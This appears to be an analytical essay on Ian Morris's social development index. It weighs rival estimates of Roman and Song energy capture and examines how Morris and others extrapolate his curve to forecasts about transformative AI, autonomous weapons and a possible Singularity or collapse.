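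Robert Allen's comparison of Roman wages with Chinese ones is harder to use. He took the Roman wages from the emperor Diocletian's edict of 301 CE, which set maximum prices and wages. Morris converts Allen's wage to 1,439 kilocalories per person per day in one place and 1,836 in another, and says people could not have lived on the lower figure for long. Scheidel got 9,376 from the same edict. The official figures may have differed a good deal from actual prices and wages, and the edict came two centuries after the Roman peak. Allen's comparison is a reason to doubt that ordinary Romans were rich, but it cannot establish the energy figure for Italy in 1 CE.

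In the most relevant check, Morris himself asked what would happen if Western energy use had risen only half as much as he thought in the thousand years before 1 CE, and twice as much between 700 and 1500. Rome's figure drops from 31,000 to 25,500, and the figure for 1500 rises from 27,000 to 29,000. He says the basic pattern stays the same, and he is right about the very long run, since thousands of years of slow growth still lead up to an explosion after 1800.

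On the revised figures, the ceiling largely disappears. Western energy use falls only from 25,500 to 25,000 between 1 and 700 CE, so there is hardly a Roman peak. The West is 14 percent above the Roman level by 1500, centuries before the steam engine, and 22 percent above it in 1800, even with coal excluded. This would mean that Rome stopped growing well short of what farming could support. Morris calls the changes "rather drastic" and hard to justify from the evidence. He may be right, but his lower Roman figure is slightly above the average of Scheidel's wages, which leave out part of what people used.

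### Rival figures for China and for the whole pre-industrial world

Morris thinks it very unlikely that energy capture under the Song was as high as 35,000 kilocalories or lower than 25,000. Those limits would put the Song peak between about 37 and 47 points. Maddison's income estimates, by contrast, rise by a third between 1000 and 1500, then stay flat until 1820. This plateau is flatter than Morris's, because it excludes the growth that takes his Eastern score past Rome's by 1800, but it begins after the Song had fallen.

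Currie also objects that Morris sets some Eastern scores by comparison with the West, which assumes part of what the index is meant to measure. For example, Morris ranks Ming China's armies below those of the Habsburgs and Ottomans. The same problem affects the ceiling, because Morris set the Song energy figure partly by comparison with Rome. The similar Roman and Song peaks are therefore not independent measurements.

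Gregory Clark's history of incomes would change Morris's account the most. In Clark's reconstruction, income per person fluctuates around bare subsistence for three thousand years and rises sharply only after 1800. If that is right, there was a limit, but it was much lower than Morris's, and Rome and Song China were not special for reaching it. Morris thinks Clark overlooks everything except food. Heights fit Clark's view fairly well. Classical Greek men averaged about 168 centimetres, much the same as early modern west Europeans, and some specialists think Roman men in Italy were shorter. Houses fit Morris's view better, since a typical classical Greek house had 240 to 320 square metres under its roof, while people in the late Ice Age lived in very simple shelters. Clark nevertheless welcomed Morris's attempt to measure such things, in a review that Princeton University Press quotes.

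Clark, Maddison and Morris agree that there was an enormous change after 1800, but they disagree about the shape of the curve before then, which is where any ceiling on agrarian development has to be.

Better scores would still not show what caused development to surge or level off. The blog post *The West and the East* (2013) criticises the index for this, since those causes are what historians are arguing about. Currie agrees that a single number per society loses information about causes. He was helping to build Seshat, a historical database in which specialists record many separate traits for societies around the world. Its designers include overlapping traits so that one can stand in for another when evidence is missing. Researchers could use such data to check whether energy use, city size and state power levelled off together, or in what order, in places that Morris's index leaves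 out.

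## From coal to AI: forecasts and analogies built on the curve

Morris ends *Why the West Rules—For Now* by extending his curve into the twenty-first century, assuming that each region's score will keep growing at the rate it did between 1900 and 2000. He told an audience in 2013 that, on this assumption, the East will catch up with the West in 2103, when both will have about 5,000 points. He treats the date as a joke, since he will be dead before anyone can check it, but he takes the 5,000 points seriously. The West took 16,000 years to gain its first 900 points, and he forecasts that it will gain another 4,000 in about a century.

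### Where 5,000 points comes from

Morris called this a linear projection, but it only works with compound growth. If the West simply added another 736 points, as it did in the twentieth century, it would have about 1,640 in 2100, and the East, which gained fewer points, would never catch up. Repeating the same percentage growth gives a figure close to his:

Western score in 2100 = 906.37 × (906.37 ÷ 170.24) ≈ 4,830

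The same calculation for the East gives about 4,490. With these scores, the lines cross around 2118, so Morris presumably used slightly different figures to get 2103.

The forecast for 2100 also depends on whether one extends the total score or each trait separately. If each of the four Western traits repeats its own twentieth-century growth, the total for 2100 is about 33,000, and 97 percent of it comes from weapons and information technology, the two traits whose growth Morris estimated most loosely. The same data can therefore produce 5,000 points or 33,000, and neither figure is very reliable as a forecast.

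Morris took 5,000 points to imply cities of 140 million people, about five times the size of Tokyo in 2000. If energy use rose in the same proportion, each American would use about 1.2 million kilocalories a day. Pomeranz notes that Morris admits such things seem unimaginable and also expects information technology good enough to duplicate human minds and connect them to each other. Morris relies heavily here on Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who predicts a "Singularity" in which human biology and technology merge.

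### Singularity or Nightfall

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris 2022), Morris said that the curve will either continue towards 5,000 points or fall to zero, and that "no middle path is really possible". He ruled out a future that resembles the present with faster and shinier gadgets. He calls the fall to zero Nightfall, after an Isaac Asimov story about a planet whose people periodically burn down their own civilization.

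Morris's argument for this depends mostly on weapons. In 2013 he said he could imagine people muddling along through famines and plagues, but not while they had nuclear arms. He also thinks that every large shift of wealth and power has brought mass violence, and that another shift is under way from West to East. His last reason is that the world is now a single global society, so if it fails, there is no other society to take over. When farming societies reached their limits, most of them failed to industrialize, but this mattered little in the long run because a few succeeded and the rest could copy them. Morris thinks that if Britain had not had an industrial revolution, someone else would almost certainly have had one within a century.

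These are good reasons to fear a catastrophe, but they don't rule out a slowdown without a collapse. In Morris's own index, the West stayed between 28 and 43 points for the seventeen centuries after 1 CE, neither breaking through nor falling back to zero.

Past disasters also suggest that civilization is fairly resilient. Luke Muehlhauser, in *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory* (2017), estimated that the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 10 percent of the world's people. The First World War and the influenza that followed killed about 4 percent, and industrial growth continued. He guessed that a disaster might have to kill 15 percent or more to end the present upward trend. A full nuclear war could pass that figure, so his estimate does not contradict Morris's main worry, but it does imply that a disaster could be terrible and still fall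 well short of Nightfall.

Pomeranz objects that Morris's choice leaves out much of the world. Millions of people in poor countries use mobile phones, but Pomeranz sees no sign that they or their children will fully share in Kurzweil's network of minds. He expected almost all population growth over the next fifty years, probably 2 billion people or more, to happen in or near the tropics and outside both cores. Disaster would also be unequal, because floods threaten New York and Amsterdam as well as Kolkata and Dhaka, but the richer cities have far more money for protection. Morris scores only the leading region of each half, so his index cannot show who gets left behind.

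Pomeranz also thinks Morris dismisses conservation too quickly. Morris argues that with so many people still poor, and billions more coming, rich countries cannot solve the climate problem by using less energy, so the world must find clean ways to use more. Pomeranz agrees that the world may eventually need new energy sources, but expects them to take decades to replace fossil fuels. Saving energy could put off disaster in the meantime, even if it never produced a breakthrough. This repeats his earlier point about Rome and the Song, that a society may be able to live at a ceiling for a long time.

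By 2022 Morris was most worried about nuclear war. He expected global warming to be "nightmarish" but probably not to cause extinction. He found the growing combination of genetics, nanotechnology and computing the most earth-shattering change. Wiblin argued from precedent that the Industrial Revolution had already transformed human life once, so it was not outrageous to think that AI or genetic engineering could do it again, and Morris agreed.

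Morris was gloomy about controlling military uses of AI. He expected countries that obey a ban on autonomous weapons to lose to countries that ignore it, because a fighter plane that decides in nanoseconds will beat a human pilot who needs milliseconds. He knew of nobody who had ever succeeded in limiting the harms of a new technology. Wiblin suggested chemical and biological weapons as a counterexample, since powerful states seem to have slowed their development and greatly reduced their use. Morris replied that success depends on whom a weapon favours, and that this can change. He noted that only the richest states once had nuclear weapons, and now North Korea has them.

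### How others have used the curve

The best-known use of Morris's data in an argument about computers is the opening of *The Second Machine Age* (2014), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT (reprinted in WBUR's *Will Smarter Computers Lead To A Better World?*). They average the Eastern and Western scores and plot the result on an ordinary graph beside world population. Both lines are almost flat for thousands of years, then turn sharply upward about two centuries ago. Brynjolfsson and McAfee conclude that empires, religions and philosophies mattered little compared with the Industrial Revolution, and above all the steam engine. Early engines turned only about 1 percent of coal's energy into work, and James Watt more than tripled that share between 1765 and 1776.

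They then argue that computers are doing for mental power what steam did for muscle power. Mental power matters at least as much for progress, so a huge increase in it should also greatly benefit humanity. They leave open whether computers will bend the curve as sharply as steam did.

The graph is weaker support for this than it looks. The averaged score it plots is about 50 in 1800, 121 in 1900 and 736 in 2000, so 90 percent of the rise since 1800 came in the twentieth century. More than a third of that century's rise came from information technology, which Morris scored highly because of electronic media. Steam may have started the climb, but much of the graph's striking height comes from computers and other electronics, so the graph is a poor way to compare what steam did with what computers might do.

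Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, use Morris's data to clarify a definition. AI researchers often call a future system "transformative" if it would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, without explaining how anyone would measure that. The paper distinguishes three levels, all involving changes that people could not practically reverse:

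- Narrowly transformative AI changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- Transformative AI changes most important areas, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI also causes extreme changes in measures of human progress and well-being, comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

To illustrate the last of these, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world output and Morris's war-making scores over four thousand years, and both rise steeply with industrialization. War-making is an odd choice, because Morris's scores rise most in the twentieth century, in large part because states acquired nuclear weapons, which are the paper's own example of a narrow transformation. The paper also calls the war-making series a global average, although Morris scored only two cores.

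Muehlhauser made the same choice in his longer essay, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), which uses Morris's war-making score as a proxy for "technological empowerment". His other five measures were life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy capture and the share of people living in democracies. All six changed little for millennia and then improved or rose sharply around 1800–1870. Several of them do not depend on Morris's guesses about weapons, so together they are better evidence of a great change than the social development index alone. Muehlhauser warns that the old figures are very uncertain, and he could find no long-run data on happiness.

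### A break or an acceleration?

On an ordinary graph, almost any long period of compound growth looks flat and then nearly vertical. On a log-linear graph, where steady percentage growth makes a straight line, Morris's scores rise for most of the time since the Ice Age, and the rise gets steeper. Morris therefore called the growth since 1800 "an extreme example" of something that had been going on for thousands of years, and denied that it was a complete break with earlier history.

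The Western scores give these growth rates:

| Period | Western score | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000–4000 BCE | 4.36 to 10.95 | 0.009% | 7,500 years |
| 4000 BCE–1 CE | 10.95 to 43.30 | 0.034% | 2,000 years |
| 1–1700 CE | 43.30 to 40.98 | slightly below zero | none |
| 1700–1800 | 40.98 to 50.63 | 0.2% | 330 years |
| 1800–1900 | 50.63 to 170.24 | 1.2% | 57 years |
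| 1900–2000 | 170.24 to 906.37 | 1.7% | 41 years |

Morris is right that growth was speeding up long before coal, but the nineteenth century seems much more like a break than a continuation of that trend. Growth was almost four times faster in the four thousand years before Rome's peak than in the ten thousand years before that. In the nineteenth century it was about 35 times faster than in those four thousand years. Before Rome's peak, the growth rate rose a little faster than the development score. If that relationship had continued, the West would have grown by less than 0.2 percent a year in the nineteenth century, about a sixth of what Morris's scores show. Morris said in 2013 that the lines go almost vertical even on a log-linear graph.

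Data on the whole world economy may not show a sharp break at the Industrial Revolution. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, mentions a graph of the world economy's size against the time it took to double, on which the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend. AI Impacts calls this analysis very crude and says it has no considered view.

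If growth naturally speeds up as societies get bigger and richer, AI forecasters could expect further acceleration without having to identify a new equivalent of coal. If the Industrial Revolution was a break, they have to show why AI should cause another, and they have very few earlier cases to learn from. Pomeranz points out that the only innovation Morris offers as a model for today's problems is the energy breakthrough after 1750.

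### Is development stuck today?

Development in farming societies had stopped rising because usable energy was scarce, and coal and steam engines removed that shortage. For AI to play the same role, development would have to be at a plateau now, held there by a known constraint, and AI would have to relax that constraint.

The index shows no plateau. The West's score more than quintupled in the twentieth century:

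| Trait | 1900 | 2000 | Gain | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 100.25 | 250.00 | 149.75 | 20% |
| Organization | 61.80 | 156.37 | 94.57 | 13% |
| War-making capacity | 5.00 | 250.00 | 245.00 | 33% |
| Information technology | 3.19 | 250.00 | 246.81 | 34% |
| Total | 170.24 | 906.37 | 736.13 | 100% |

Two thirds of the gain came from weapons and information technology, but someone who distrusts those scores would still find no slowdown in energy capture. Western energy capture per person rose about two and a half times in the nineteenth century and by about the same factor in the twentieth.

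The index stops in 2000, so it cannot show what has happened since. Pomeranz thinks the world may be approaching a new limit, set by the damage from burning fossil fuels rather than by a shortage of mental power.

AI could still speed up growth that has not plateaued, as twentieth-century technology did. The relevant precedent would then be faster growth in an already growing economy, and the ceiling that Rome and Song China reached would have little relevance.

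### Which constraint would AI lift?

People could at least estimate the energy constraint, because a given area of land grows only so much food and fuel. Nobody has a similar figure for how far a shortage of thinking holds society back. Brynjolfsson and McAfee refer broadly to mental power. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone more specifically suggest that radical change could come from AI that does most economically useful work or automates much of science. On that view, skilled labour and research effort are the scarce resources.

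The paper calls such systems plausible but does not assess the case for them in detail. Even if they arrive, they would help most in subjects such as mathematics, where the work takes little besides thought and others can check a proof. Most of what Morris's index measures also needs fuel, materials, construction and cooperation.

Even steam took decades to have large effects. In 1800, a generation after Watt's improvements, the West's score was only 17 percent above Rome's. The economist Carlota Perez (2017), in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?*, found similar delays in later cases. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s had its main effect on the economy after 1851, and electricity took about thirty years to raise American productivity substantially. A technology that will never transform the economy also has small effects at first, so small early gains from AI would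 not settle whether it will.

Institutions are one reason for such delays. Perez counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, while Brynjolfsson and McAfee see two machine ages. She argues that in each of the five, firms and governments had to learn new ways of organizing work before most of the benefits arrived, and that political choices strongly affected who received them.

Energy is the other remaining constraint. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, argues that prosperity, however people define it, ultimately depends on energy. Unlike coal, AI uses energy rather than supplying it. AI might help scientists invent cleaner or cheaper sources, but people would still have to build the power stations and grids, which is the slow step in Pomeranz's objection.

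An updated index would not resolve much of this. Anyone who scored the West for 2026 would have to decide how much more capable AI is than the electronic media of 2000, as Morris did for earlier technologies. A multiplier of two would add a few hundred points to the score, while fifty would add more than 12,000. Morris anticipated this kind of problem in 2013, when a questioner suggested that information technology might make city size a bad measure of organization. He replied that designing such an index then might look like "a great joke" in twenty or thirty years.
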